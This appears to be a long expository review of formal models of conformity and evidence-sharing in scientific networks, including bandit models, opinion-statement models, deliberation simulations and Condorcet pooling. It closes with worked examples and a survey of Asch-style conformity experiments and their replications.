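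Network structure also has a strong effect in the very different model of *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026), where agents learn by trial and error to guess the truth and are rewarded for both accuracy and conformity. On networks from the social media site Bluesky and the US Congress, accuracy fell sharply once the weight on conformity passed about 0.3 and 0.45 respectively. Beyond those points, both networks did worse than a small one based on the Hadza, a hunter-gatherer people, where some conformity helped during the intermediate steps. The larger networks may do worse because agents rewarded for conformity guess at once, before they have any information, and these guesses drown out the informed ones. Size and shape both contributed to the lower accuracy. The agents see guesses rather than experimental results, so the thresholds cannot be compared with values of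 *k*.

### Separating evidence from pressure

In Weatherall and O'Connor's model, the same links carry evidence and pressure, so their results cannot show which one causes the effect of network shape. Later models partly separate the two. Fazelpour and Steel divide ten agents in a complete network into two social groups. Everyone sees everyone's results, but agents want to match only members of their own group. An agent's payoff from an arm is a weighted average of the arm's expected success rate and the share of all ten agents who are in the agent's group and use that arm. The weight on that share is between 0 and 1 and is the same for every agent.

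When this weight was small, mixed networks did better than uniform ones, and a single outsider was enough to produce the benefit. At higher weights, uniform networks did better, because the two groups in a mixed network tended to settle on different arms.

The formula shows how both results can arise. Suppose an agent's whole group is on A. At a weight of 0.0125, B must appear better by about 0.013 for the agent to switch in a uniform network, but only by about 0.006 in one divided five and five. If B's true advantage is 0.01, a well-informed agent will therefore switch only in the mixed network. At a weight of 0.025, the thresholds rise to about 0.026 and 0.013, and the agent will not switch in either network. These figures use the success rates of 0.5 and 0.51 that Fazelpour and Steel give in one footnote, but they give the difference as 0.1 in another.

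In Fazelpour and Steel's complete networks, every agent sees all the results for both arms. These networks can nevertheless stay polarized, unlike Weatherall and O'Connor's complete networks, because agents differ in whose approval they care about.

Fazelpour and Rubin's *Diversity and homophily in group inquiry* uses the same kind of payoff in larger, incomplete networks. It simulates 40 agents in two equal groups and varies how much more likely agents are to link to their own group, while keeping the overall density of links fixed. The arms succeed 49.9% and 50% of the time, so a very small weight on conformity is enough to matter. The last two columns show how often all agents ended up using the better arm. The shares in the second column are calculated from the set-up.

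| Links within a group, compared with links between groups | Average share of links within own group | Conformity weight 0.004 | Conformity weight 0.012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 49% | 90% | 61% |
| Twice as likely | 66% | 80% | 51% |
| Eight times as likely | 88% | 60% | 38% |

In these simulations, clustering made no appreciable difference to how often groups eventually succeeded unless agents were conformist. It then became harmful because it surrounded agents with more of the people they wanted to match.

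Fazelpour and Rubin also weakened the flow of evidence between the groups. When agents counted results from the other group at a tenth of their value, the figures at a weight of 0.004 fell to 84%, 62% and 45%. So access to outside evidence matters, but the loss did not grow steadily with clustering. At a weight of 0.004, the loss was largest where links within a group were twice as likely, and at 0.012 it was smallest where they were eight times as likely.

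Neither of these later models completely separates evidence from pressure. A neighbour from the other group shares results without pressuring the agent to choose the same arm, but it also dilutes the pressure from the agent's own group. Fazelpour and Steel included this effect because experiments had found that people conform less in mixed company. A scientist who reads results from the whole field but worries only about the opinion of a few close colleagues would get the evidence without any reduction in pressure.

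## Conformity in what scientists say

In the models so far, conformity affects which arm an agent pulls, but agents always report their results truthfully. Scientists also share opinions, often without showing any data, and they may change what they say to fit in. Mohseni and Williams (2019), in *Truth and Conformity on Networks*, model a group whose members hear only each other's opinions. They had in mind public debates, such as those about which of two candidates is better qualified for office. Weatherall and O'Connor think scientists usually do better than this, because they can share data directly.

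### The payoff for a statement

In the model, one of two states of the world is true, such as a method working or not working. Each turn, a randomly chosen agent gets private evidence, updates its belief by Bayes' rule and publicly endorses one of the two states. All the other agents then update their own beliefs based on that statement.

Since everyone hears everyone, the links in this network carry no information. They only determine whom an agent wants to agree with, so the model separates information from pressure completely. An agent's payoff for making a statement is

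*αP* + (1 − *α*)*N*

where *P* is the agent's belief that the statement is true and *N* is the share of its neighbours who have made the same statement. The truth-seeking weight *α* lies between 0 and 1 and varies between agents. Listeners know how common each value is, but not which value a particular speaker has. Agents never find out whether they were right, so *α* rewards saying what one believes, not being correct.

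If all of an agent's neighbours say the opposite of what it believes, its payoff for speaking honestly is *αP*, and its payoff for going along with them is *α*(1 − *P*) + (1 − *α*). Honesty has the higher payoff only if 2*αP* is greater than 1.

This example is calculated from the rule, not taken from Mohseni and Williams. An agent that is 80% sure will contradict unanimous neighbours only if its *α* is above 0.625. If *α* is spread evenly from 0 to 1, 37.5% of such agents will dissent. An agent that is 60% sure needs an *α* above about 0.83, so only about 17% of these agents will dissent. Even an agent that is certain needs an *α* above 0.5, so half of all agents would never contradict unanimous neighbours.

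The rule uses the share of neighbours, not their number, so a single neighbour exerts as much pressure as nine who all agree.

### What listeners can infer

Listeners know the payoff rule and can see what the speaker's neighbours have said, so the same statement can tell them different things.

An agent that repeats what all its neighbours say may believe it, or may privately doubt it and conform. Listeners can rule out only that the agent both strongly disagrees and cares a great deal about the truth. If the neighbours are evenly split, the pressures cancel and the agent says what it believes, whatever its *α*. Listeners then learn which side it favours but little about how confident it is. An agent that contradicts all its neighbours must care about the truth and be fairly confident.

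The table gives figures for these three cases, calculated from the model rather than taken from Mohseni and Williams's paper. Listeners start 50% sure that a statement is true, and *α* is again spread evenly. As in Mohseni and Williams's simulations, each piece of evidence is a number *σ* between 0 and 1, with density 2*σ* if the statement is true and 2 − 2*σ* if it is false. An agent that starts 50% sure and draws 0.8 becomes 80% sure.

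| Speaker's neighbours | Chance of the statement if it is true | Chance of the statement if it is false | Listeners' belief after hearing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All say the same | 94% | 75% | 56% |
| Evenly split | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| All say the opposite | 25% | 6% | 81% |

A dissenting statement moves opinion most, from 50% to 81%, because few agents would make it if it were false. Mohseni and Williams prove more generally that a statement is more informative when more of the speaker's neighbours say the opposite.

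But in this example, an agent with unanimous neighbours contradicts them only about 15% of the time. Otherwise it agrees with them, which shifts listeners' beliefs by only 6 percentage points. The average shift is about 10 points when the neighbours are unanimous, compared with 25 when they are evenly split. Statements made under balanced pressure are therefore the most informative on average. Mohseni and Williams did not prove this, but their calculations confirmed it for several distributions of *α* and of evidence.

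A listener who ignored conformity would move to 75% in all three cases, giving too much weight to agreement and too little to dissent.

### Which networks encourage honest statements

Mohseni and Williams simulated groups of 2 to 20 agents on five kinds of network: complete networks, circles (the rings of the earlier models), stars, random networks, and regular networks in which each agent is linked to half the group. At the start, all the agents declared for the true state, all declared for the false one, or they were evenly divided. Their shared initial belief in the true state was 25%, 50% or 75%. Mohseni and Williams ran each combination of settings 10,000 times, with 100 turns per run.

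Circle networks did best and star networks did worst, in both agents' beliefs and their statements. In between, regular networks usually did better than random ones, and random ones better than complete ones. Without conformity, network shape would have made no difference, since every agent hears every statement.

The best network at a given moment depends on how divided the group is. The table below extends the example to large networks. It shows how many percentage points the next statement moves listeners towards the truth, on average, if they start at 50%. Without conformity, every entry would be 12.5.

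| Network | Group evenly divided | One in ten disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 12.5 | 4.1 |
| Circle | 8.0 | 5.2 |
| Star | 3.6 | 3.6 |

In a complete network, each agent's neighbours reflect the whole group, so everyone is free to speak honestly when the group is evenly divided and under pressure to conform when it is close to consensus. In a circle, the two agents next to a single dissenter each have one neighbour who agrees with the dissenter and one who doesn't, so both can say what they think. In a complete network of ten, a single dissenter reduces the pressure on the others only slightly. An agent that is 80% sure the dissenter is right needs an *α* above about 0.56 to say so, compared with 0.625 without the dissenter. In a large star, almost every agent has only the centre as a neighbour, so it is always under pressure to say what the centre says.

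Mohseni and Williams prove that no large network is more informative than the complete network when opinion is evenly divided, and none is more informative than the circle when opinion is near consensus. The circle probably did best overall because agents who learn from each other and want to agree spend most of their time near consensus.

The calculation behind these proofs treats an agent's neighbours as a random sample of the group. This favours the circle, because conformity tends to create runs of agents who all say the same thing. If a circle of 100 agents is split into two halves, with everyone in each half saying the same thing, only four agents have two neighbours who disagree with each other, compared with about fifty under random mixing.

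Here, when the network is near consensus, fewer links make it more likely that someone's contacts hold mixed views, which lets that person speak freely. This differs from the Zollman effect, in which fewer links limit how far a run of bad results spreads.

### Why the group eventually finds the truth

Mohseni and Williams prove that, with probability 1, every agent will eventually believe and state the truth, whatever the shape of the network. They do this by tracking the public belief, which is what someone would believe after hearing every statement but seeing no private evidence.

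The public belief gives some odds against the truth, and each statement multiplies these odds by the chance of hearing it if the truth were otherwise, divided by the actual chance of hearing it. In the first row of the first table, agreement with a true statement multiplies the odds by 0.75/0.94, or about 0.8. Dissent, which happens about 6% of the time, multiplies them by about 4.4. On average, the odds stay exactly the same.

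A quantity that never goes below zero and stays level on average must eventually settle. The odds cannot grow without limit, so the group cannot become certain of something false. They also cannot settle at a positive value, because statements keep carrying information that would move them, so they must shrink to zero. Mohseni and Williams take this result from a theorem by Smith and Sørensen (2000).

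What agents say then follows from what they believe. Once the public belief in the truth stays above one half, there will eventually be a run of turns in which everyone states the truth, and nobody dissents after that. Listeners would know that a dissenter thinks the truth less likely than not, so dissent would push the public belief below one half, which contradicts its staying above.

The proof assumes that evidence can be arbitrarily strong. If the strongest possible evidence multiplied the odds by at most ten, it could not persuade anyone in a group that was already 99% sure of something false. The proof also assumes that some agents care almost only about the truth. If everyone's *α* were below 0.5, no one would ever contradict unanimous neighbours.

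Listeners also have to discount correctly for conformity, which requires knowing how common it is, how strong evidence tends to be, and what each speaker's neighbours have said. This is difficult, because people often cannot tell whether a colleague is being polite.

The proof also assumes that each speaker's *α* is newly drawn. Weatherall and O'Connor, who discuss a 2017 version of the paper, explain that each agent "dies" after speaking and a new one replaces it. A fixed group, by contrast, might contain no one willing to dissent. If ten agents have values of *α* drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 1, there is a 1 in 1,024 chance that all ten are below 0.5. If such a group starts out unanimously wrong, it will never hear a dissenting statement.

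Even when all these conditions hold, the truth can take a long time to emerge. Suppose a group is unanimous and 99% sure of something false. With the evidence and the even spread of *α* used above, the chance that the next speaker dissents is 0.5%, or one turn in 200. Mohseni and Williams's simulations last 100 turns.

The proof implies that when someone dissents, the public belief in the truth jumps from 1% to more than 50%, because listeners realise that only very strong evidence could have persuaded the speaker. Real colleagues would probably doubt the dissenter's judgement first, as Semmelweis's colleagues did.

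### Why Weatherall and O'Connor's agents can stay wrong

Weatherall and O'Connor conclude from their own results that this convergence is "not robust across modeling choices". The agents in their model can keep choosing the worse arm forever, mainly because of where their evidence comes from.

Every speaker in Mohseni and Williams's model gets new evidence about the question, whatever the group has said, whereas the bandit model produces no more results for arm B once everyone has moved to arm A.

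The models also differ in whether anyone goes first. In Mohseni and Williams's model, someone with a high enough *α* eventually speaks up. Weatherall and O'Connor's agents all have the same *k*, so when *k* is high, nobody goes first, even in the subgroup where everyone knows that B is better.

The better model to use depends on whether people keep getting evidence when they conform. A voter who praises the candidate her friends prefer will still see news about both candidates. A doctor who follows his colleagues and doesn't wash his hands sees no results from hand-washing. A scientist who misstates her opinion is more like the voter if someone else is running the relevant experiments. But if she also gives up the experiments she privately favours, she is more like the doctor.

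### Listeners who take statements at face value

Buechel, Hellmann and Klößner (2014), in *Opinion Dynamics and Wisdom under Conformity*, drop the assumption that listeners discount for conformity. In their model, an opinion is a number, such as an estimate of a growth rate. Agents shade what they say towards what their neighbours say:

stated opinion = (1 − *δ*) × true opinion + *δ* × average of neighbours' stated opinions

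The weight *δ* measures conformity. An agent with a true opinion of 10 and a *δ* of 0.5 will say 15 if its neighbours say 20 on average. After each round of discussion, agents move their true opinions towards what they have heard, as if everyone had been honest. Buechel and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people failed to allow for repeated information even in groups of four.

If nobody has a negative *δ* and everyone gives some weight to their own opinion, opinions settle. In a group where everyone influences everyone else, directly or through others, they settle on a single number. Stated and true opinions then match, so no hidden dissent remains, although the shared estimate may be poor.

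An agent's influence on the group's final estimate is proportional to its centrality multiplied by 1 − *δ*. Centrality measures how much others listen to an agent, with more weight given to listeners who are themselves widely heard. Agents who conform lose influence because their statements partly repeat what others have said. If everyone conforms equally, these losses cancel and the group reaches the same estimate as if everyone had been honest.

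Accuracy can improve or worsen when some agents conform more than others. In one example from Buechel and colleagues, two agents start with independent, unbiased estimates. The first has an error variance of 6 and 80% of the influence, and the second has an error variance of 4 and 20% of the influence. The table shows how the accuracy of their final estimate depends on which of them conforms.

| Who conforms | First agent's influence | Second agent's influence | Expected squared error |
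|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80% | 20% | 4.0 |
| Second agent, *δ* = 5/9 | 90% | 10% | 4.9 |
| First agent, *δ* = 5/6 | 40% | 60% | 2.4 |

The group does best when each agent's influence matches the precision of its information. Conformity helps if it quiets agents with too much influence for the precision of their information, and does harm if it quiets those with too little.

This benefit depends on agents having only their initial estimates to combine. In the bandit model, conformity can stop agents from collecting new evidence, but here there is none to collect. It is also unclear why the right people would be the ones to conform. A prominent scientist with a weak case may feel less pressure to conform than a newcomer with a strong one.

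### Speaking in turn at a meeting

Committees and panels often have to decide after only a few rounds of discussion. *Improving Deliberations by Reducing Misrepresentation Effects* (Imbert, Boyer-Kassem and colleagues, 2018) simulates groups that choose between two options by majority vote. Each member's private opinion is a random number between 0 and 1, and the member favours one option if it is below 0.5 and the other if it is above. Members speak in turn and can say only 0.25, for the first option, or 0.75, for the second. The first speaker is honest. Each later speaker takes a weighted average of their private opinion and the average of what others have said, then states whichever of the two values is closer.

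The misrepresentation rate is the weight given to what others have said. Imbert and colleagues call it *α*, and a higher value means more conformity, whereas a higher value of Mohseni and Williams's *α* means less.

Suppose the rate is 0.5 and the first four speakers have all said 0.75. A fifth speaker with a private opinion of 0.3 gets an average of 0.525, so they also say 0.75. Half of the people who privately disagree would do the same, but only a quarter would if one of the four had dissented.

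Imbert and colleagues call a decision distorted if the public vote goes the other way from a secret ballot. Since the options are symmetrical, at most half of all decisions can be distorted on average. After one round in a random order, groups of five had these results:

| Misrepresentation rate | Distorted decisions |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% |
| 0.3 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 16% |
| 0.7 | 31% |

Above a rate of two thirds, everyone repeats the first speaker, so the meeting might as well end after one person has spoken.

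Below that level, more discussion helps. At a rate of 0.5, three rounds of discussion instead of one cut the distortion in groups of five to almost a third of its level after one round. Some members who conformed at first dissented after hearing others do so. Larger groups did worse after one round, with 22% of decisions distorted in groups of 25, but they improved more in later rounds. Members usually stopped changing what they said after two or three rounds, and further rounds then made little difference.

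When members spoke in order of their private opinions, as might happen if like-minded people sat together, distortion after one round was up to 2.5 times as high as when they spoke in random order. A chair who calls on allies first could produce the same effect.

Letting members say whether they were "rather" or "absolutely" in favour of an option reduced distortion in groups of five from 31% to 10% after three rounds when the misrepresentation rate was 0.7, because members could dissent mildly. When the rate was 0.3, it raised distortion from 0.9% to between 3% and 4%.

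Neither option in this model is correct, so a distorted decision is not necessarily wrong. Private opinions also never change, so the model leaves out the main reason for holding a discussion. Imbert and colleagues recommend several rounds, a random speaking order and openness to dissent, but they also call for experiments with real groups.

In the model, a secret ballot would remove the distortion, but many scientific panels need members to answer for their votes. Imbert and colleagues point to a compromise that the US Food and Drug Administration adopted for its advisory committees in 2007. Members vote secretly, then disclose and explain their votes. This stops them from copying each other during the vote, but they may still take colleagues' likely reactions into account.

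## When conformity helps a group, and what weakens its harm

Copying colleagues can also make a group more accurate. If people have different pieces of information but share only their opinions, each can learn from what most of the others think. In *Social structure and the effects of conformity*, Zollman (2010) modelled this situation and found that conformity made beliefs more reliable in some contexts.

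### Pooling independent opinions

In Zollman's model, as Weatherall and O'Connor describe it, agents choose between two theories. At the start, each agent gets one piece of private information, which points to the true theory with a fixed probability, and states its opinion. In later rounds, every agent adopts the opinion that most of its neighbours hold, without gathering more evidence. Conforming in this way often raised agents' chance of ending up with the correct belief, although the result depended on the shape of the network and the quality of the private information.

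The reason comes from a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If people form their opinions independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the group grows. Suppose three such judges are each right 70% of the time. All three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³), and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. So a judge who adopts the others' opinion whenever they both disagree with her raises her accuracy from 70% to 78.4%.

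The table shows how often the majority is right in larger groups and with better or worse judges.

| Each judge is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 78% | 84% | 90% |
| 55% of the time | 57% | 59% | 62% |
| 40% of the time | 35% | 32% | 27% |

The last row shows that following the majority makes things worse if most people start out mistaken. Weatherall and O'Connor think this is common when a practice is new. Most doctors were sceptical of hand-washing when they first heard about it, so a doctor who polled his colleagues would have become more confident in the wrong answer.

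Shared errors also limit the benefit. Suppose a flaw in a standard test misleads all the judges in 25% of cases, and each judge is independently right 93% of the time in the rest. Each judge is still right about 70% of the time overall, but the majority can be right at most 75% of the time, however many judges there are. Scientists who trained together, read the same papers and use the same instruments will probably share many of their errors.

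The network matters because it determines how many independent opinions reach each agent. In a complete network of 101 agents who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right. If the agents instead form a large ring and each adopts the majority view among itself and its two neighbours, the average agent is right 78% of the time after one round. Two adjacent agents who agree always outvote their other neighbours, so two adjacent wrong agents stay wrong forever. Average accuracy therefore settles at about 81%, however large the ring is. If everyone copied one prominent colleague, average accuracy would stay at 70%. These figures come from applying the majority rule to simple cases, not from Zollman's simulations.

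More links help here because agents only pool their first opinions, so they have no later evidence to lose. In the bandit model, more links can spread a run of bad results too widely.

Zollman also found that some ways of reducing conformity don't help, even where conformity does harm. Judging by the ring, this may be because cutting links leaves an agent with fewer independent opinions to learn from, as well as fewer people to copy.

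### When colleagues share their data

Weatherall and O'Connor accept that pooling has benefits, but they think these arise only where people need to imitate each other to share information. Agents in their own model see their neighbours' results directly and can keep collecting more, which removes most of the advantage of imitation.

Data also contain more information than votes. Suppose three doctors each try a new treatment on ten patients, and the old treatment works half the time. Two of the doctors see four recoveries each, and the third sees ten. If each doctor votes based on their own results, the new treatment loses two to one. But the combined data show 18 recoveries in 30 patients, or 60%, which favours the new treatment. A doctor who has seen all 30 results learns nothing more from the vote, and would do worse by following it.

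Conformity can still save time. Weatherall and O'Connor give the example of three agents in a line, where the first prefers B and the other two prefer A. The second agent sees the first one's results and switches to B. Without conformity, the third agent waits until the second's results convince it. With conformity, it may switch straight away, because its only neighbour now uses B and the advantage it must see in B before choosing it has fallen from 2*k* to −2*k*. If *k* is 0.02, it will switch even if it still thinks B is worse by 0.03.

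The same pressure can also prevent B from spreading at all. At the start, the first agent's only neighbour uses A, so the agent will give up B unless it thinks B is better by more than 0.04. Conformity speeds up the spread of a good practice only after someone has resisted the pressure to conform for long enough to get the practice started.

In cycle networks, Weatherall and O'Connor found that increasing *k* could cut the number of rounds before everyone used B by 25% or more, while barely changing how often groups reached that point. An agent on A with a B user on each side has a hurdle of −4*k*, so it switches to B quickly. An agent inside a stretch of B users has the same hurdle and will usually stay on B through a run of bad results. Agents at the border between A users and B users still follow the evidence. Conformity in a cycle therefore mainly helps complete and protect changes that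 evidence has started.

### Occasional experiments

When agents in Weatherall and O'Connor's model occasionally choose on belief alone, a group stuck on A gets some new evidence about B. Whether the group switches to B depends heavily on how often its members experiment this way. Suppose ten agents in a complete network all use A but privately believe that B is slightly better, and *k* is 0.1. If five of them try B in the same round, each of the other five sees more colleagues using B than A and switches. The first five go back to A, but one more experiment is then enough to move the whole group to B. If fewer than five try B, everyone returns to A. The chances below follow from these thresholds.

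| Chance that an agent experiments in a given round | Chance that at least five try B in the same round |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 41 million |
| 10% | 1 in 610 |
| 30% | 1 in 7 |

In a run of 10,000 rounds, a group like this would almost certainly escape if its members experimented 10% of the time, but almost certainly would not if they experimented 1% of the time. This fits Weatherall and O'Connor's finding that rare experiments made little difference. A coincidence of this kind could also move a group from B to A, but Weatherall and O'Connor consider this less likely because most agents will have learned that B is better.

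Even with experimentation, conformity did harm in most networks and at most settings. An exception was the complete network, where strong conformity combined with experimentation could improve agents' choices. Agents there see so much of the same evidence that, without conformity, they quickly agree, sometimes on the wrong arm. Weatherall and O'Connor attribute the improvement to agents who keep a minority belief while using the majority's arm, and whose occasional experiments eventually give the others evidence for that belief.

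This is weak support for conformity, because an agent in the model experiments by choosing on belief alone. Agents with no wish to conform already do that, so experimentation changes nothing for them, and if they all believe in A, they will never test B again. A more direct remedy would be for agents to occasionally try an arm they think is worse. That would keep evidence coming in without conformity, though agents would lose some payoff.

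### Mixed groups and the pressure to agree

The pressure to conform may also be weaker when a group's members do not all identify with each other. Fazelpour and Steel base their model on experiments with mixed groups. In one of these, by Levine and colleagues (2014), people traded property in a fictional online market after sitting in a room where they could see the other traders. Ethnically mixed groups set more accurate prices and had fewer bubbles than ethnically uniform ones, and differences in individual skill did not explain the gap.

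In another experiment, by Phillips, Liljenquist and Neale (2009), three members of the same fraternity or sorority discussed a murder mystery for five minutes before a newcomer joined them. Groups whose newcomer came from a different fraternity or sorority were more likely to identify the culprit, but their members were less confident and thought the discussion had gone less well.

Fazelpour and Steel point out that such samples are usually small and that people from different groups may also approach problems differently. A simulation can rule out those differences by making all the agents equally able. In their simulations, where agents want to match only their own group, one outsider was enough to reduce the harm when the weight on conformity was small.

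Their payoff rule suggests why one person can matter so much. Suppose the weight is 0.0125 and all ten agents are choosing A. In a uniform group, B must appear better by about 0.013 before anyone will try it. A lone outsider matches only its own last choice, which the rule also counts, so B needs to appear better by only about 0.001. An outsider that favours B will keep testing it, and all nine colleagues will see the results.

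Fazelpour and Steel identify two benefits. Dissenters can act on what they believe, and agents who sincerely agree with the majority may change their minds after seeing results for the neglected arm. Polarization outweighs both benefits when the pressure to conform is strong. An organisation that brings in outsiders without reducing strong pressure within each group may therefore split into two camps.

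### When distrust between groups helps

Fazelpour and Steel also model informational influence, which works through beliefs rather than a desire to match others. Agents give less weight to results from members of the other group, and a trust factor *w* sets that weight. If *w* is 0.1 and a member of the other group reports 600 successes in 1,000 trials, an agent counts this as 60 successes in 100. The distrust is unjustified, because both groups collect equally good data.

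The task is hard because one arm succeeds 50% of the time and the other 50.1%. Agents pull an arm 1,000 times per round for 3,000 rounds, and Fazelpour and Steel repeated each simulation 10,000 times. In complete networks with two equal groups, moderate distrust produced better results than full trust. With full trust, a misleading run of results affects everyone at once. Distrust slows its spread between the groups, much as fewer links would. The benefit was largest when the two groups were the same size.

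Extreme distrust was worse than full trust, and it can quickly isolate a group. Suppose five agents abandon the better arm after 50,000 trials of their own, while the five agents in the other group keep using it. The table shows how long it would take the first group to receive new evidence about that arm with as much weight as those trials.

| Trust factor *w* | Trials counted per round | Rounds needed |
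|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 10 |
| 0.025 | 125 | 400 |
| 0.005 | 25 | 2,000 |

With a trust factor of 0.005, a correction would take up most of the simulation. More time does not always help. In complete networks of ten agents with equal groups, Fazelpour and Steel found that a trust factor of 0.001 still gave worse results than full trust after 20,000 rounds, while a factor of 0.1 gave better results than full trust in fewer than 200 rounds.

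The benefit of distrust also depends on the network. In a cycle, information already travels slowly, so moderate distrust delayed the group further without making it more reliable. The benefit probably depends on the difficulty of the problem too, since Rosenstock and colleagues found that limiting communication helps only for some settings of these models.

Fazelpour and Steel warn that their results give managers no reason to encourage distrust between employees. The best level of distrust would be hard to find in practice, and the model omits unequal power and the possibility that people in a distrusted minority will leave. A group could get some of the same protection, without anyone having to think less of a colleague's work, by asking two teams to reach provisional conclusions separately before they compare data.

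### Associating with similar people

Homophily is the tendency to associate with people like oneself. Fazelpour and Rubin modelled it in a 2024 paper and concluded that a social factor can help or harm a group depending on the form it takes. Clustering by identity did clear harm in their simulations when agents also wanted to match their own group, but it can be harmless or even useful without that pressure to conform.

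The speed of learning is one example. Fazelpour and Rubin (2022), in *Diversity and homophily in social networks*, simulated 40 agents in two equal groups, with no pressure to conform and a trust factor of 0.1 between the groups. When agents were equally likely to form links within and between groups, they typically took about 690 rounds to stop changing arms. When links within a group were eight times as likely as links between groups, they took about 370. The total density of links was the same both times. The clustered agents probably learned faster because they got more of their results from agents they trusted.

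The complete network settled in about eight rounds, but it was less reliable in the long run. Whether it is preferable depends on how much harm a delay does compared with a permanent mistake.

Distrust did much more harm when it depended on differences of opinion. In another version of the model, an agent's trust in a neighbour is the share of past rounds in which they chose the same arm. If they agreed in three rounds out of ten, the agent gives the neighbour's results 30% of full weight. In groups of ten on random networks, 32% of runs ended with lasting clusters of opposed opinions, compared with 4% when trust depended on identity.

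Fazelpour and Rubin's explanation is that agents in small groups start with few neighbours and can soon be left with only evidence that confirms what they already believe. Identity is unrelated to belief at the start of these simulations, so an agent that distrusts the other group still hears views different from its own, while an agent that distrusts everyone who disagrees with it does not. Larger groups did better, but even in groups of twelve, 26% of runs were divided.

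### Variety or moderate independence

A group that needs less conformity could include a few very independent people or make everyone slightly more independent. Sulik, Bahrami and Deroy argue in *Tolerance for failure unleashes the benefits of cognitive diversity* that earlier simulation studies confused these two options. Researchers mixed "mavericks", who explored alone, with conformists, who followed others, and credited the mixture for the group's success. But a group of two complete mavericks and eight complete conformists has the same average independence as ten people who each explore alone 20% of the time.

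To separate the two explanations, Sulik and colleagues use a model in which 40 agents explore a landscape instead of choosing between arms. Each position is a scientific approach, and its height is the value of working on it. The landscape has two high peaks. Agents extract value from their position and gradually use it up, so a group does best if it finds both peaks and enough members work on each.

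An agent that starts going downhill looks for others in better positions. It will follow someone only if the height it would gain per step of the journey is at least its social learning threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, someone ten steps away must be at least five units higher. A conformist has a low threshold, so it will follow almost anyone higher up.

Across 3,000 simulations, Sulik and colleagues compared groups whose members all had the same threshold with groups whose members had different thresholds but the same average. The two kinds of group did about equally well, and performance depended on the average. Groups with low thresholds gathered on the first peak they found and usually missed the second, while those with an average of 0.5 did much better. Raising the average further helped only slightly. On smooth landscapes, the threshold made no difference, because the first agent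 to start climbing a peak gave such a clear signal that everyone followed.

Mixed groups could also outperform uniform ones when agents were able to continue downhill for a while before changing direction, which Sulik and colleagues call tolerance for failure. A scientist who must abandon a project at the first setback has little chance to benefit from an unusual approach.

Their result concerns agents who follow others to get a better position and can see accurately how good that position is. It does not carry over to people who conform to fit in. In Weatherall and O'Connor's payoff rule, differences between agents can matter even if the average wish to conform stays the same. For example, a complete network of ten agents, each with a *k* of 0.003, stays on A even if everyone knows that B is better by 0.05. If one agent instead has a *k* of zero and the other nine have a *k* of about 0.0033,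 the average is unchanged, but the first agent will use B if it believes B is better. The others then need B to be better by only about 0.047 to switch, so its advantage of 0.05 is enough.

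## How much people conform, and how to tell conformity from other causes of agreement

The results of these models depend heavily on how much weight agents give to matching each other, and the modellers chose those values themselves. Psychologists have measured how often people go along with a group, but mostly with students answering questions much simpler than scientific ones.

### Asch's line experiments

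Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, placed one male student in a group with usually seven to nine confederates, students who were secretly working for the experimenter. Everyone said aloud which of three lines was as long as a standard line, and the real participant answered next to last. In 12 of the 18 trials (the critical trials), the confederates all gave the same wrong answer, which was off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. When 37 other students judged the lines without hearing anyone else, they made errors less than 1% of the time. The 123 students who heard the confederates made errors in 36.8% of the critical trials.

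Students varied widely around the average. Of the 123, 29 never made an error and six made one every time, so the other 95% went against the group at least once. Griggs reviewed 20 textbooks and found that none mentioned this 95% figure, although 16 gave the share of students who had yielded at least once, according to The Psychologist.

Asch also gave 19 students 36 critical trials instead of 12. The error rate stayed at about 38%, and most students conformed about as often later as they had at the start. People therefore seem to differ quite consistently in how readily they conform, at least within one session. Weatherall and O'Connor give all agents the same value of *k*, which leaves out these differences and so may exaggerate how often groups get stuck.

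In another variation, 14 students wrote their answers down while the confederates still spoke aloud. Errors fell to 12.5%. All but one assumed the experimenter would compare their answers with the group's, so they may still have felt some pressure.

### Later measurements

*Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined 133 experiments that used Asch's task, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. People followed the group in 29% of critical trials on average, but the figure ranged from 0% to 60% between experiments. Strict replications of Asch's 1956 study averaged 25%, well below his own result. In the United States, where 97 of the experiments took place, conformity had declined since the 1950s. Conformity was higher in countries where people put more weight on the group and less on the individual.

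Participants in the American experiments also conformed less when the majority came from outside their own group. This supports Fazelpour and Steel's assumption that agents mainly want to match people like themselves.

In Bond and Smith's comparison of 133 experiments, hiding participants' answers from the majority made no significant difference to conformity. This is some evidence against the idea that people conform to avoid disapproval, but only 14 of the experiments hid the answers, and the studies differed in other ways. Asch and, separately, Deutsch and Gerard varied how private the answers were while keeping the task the same, and both found less conformity when answers were more private. Their samples were very small, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

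Recent results are close to Asch's. In *The power of social influence* (2023), Franzen and Mader analysed the answers of 202 students in Bern, each seated with five confederates. Students who were not paid for accuracy made errors in 33% of critical trials, ranging from 10% to 47% depending on the lines. Franzen and Mader also cite a replication with 95 students in Bosnia and Herzegovina, which found 35%.

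The Bern students then answered five yes-or-no questions about politics, for which they could not see a correct answer. 72% of students agreed that Swiss trade unions should have more power when the confederates said so, compared with 29% when the confederates said the opposite. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points.

The figures for political opinions and for lines measure different things, though Franzen and Mader consider them strikingly similar. The line experiment compares people under pressure with people answering alone, who make almost no errors, while the political experiment compares people under pressure in opposite directions. The effect of pressure in one direction may therefore be only about half the gap. Nobody asked the students for their opinions again in private, so it is unclear how many had changed their minds.

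### When being right matters more

*The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research* (Baron, Vandello and Brunsman, 1996) tested whether people conform less when they have more reason to be accurate. According to Franzen and Mader's account, 90 participants did eyewitness tasks, such as picking a man out of a line-up, alongside two confederates who agreed on wrong answers. Some participants could win $20 for being among the most accurate 12%. The prize cut conformity by about half, to 15%, on easy tasks but increased it on hard ones.

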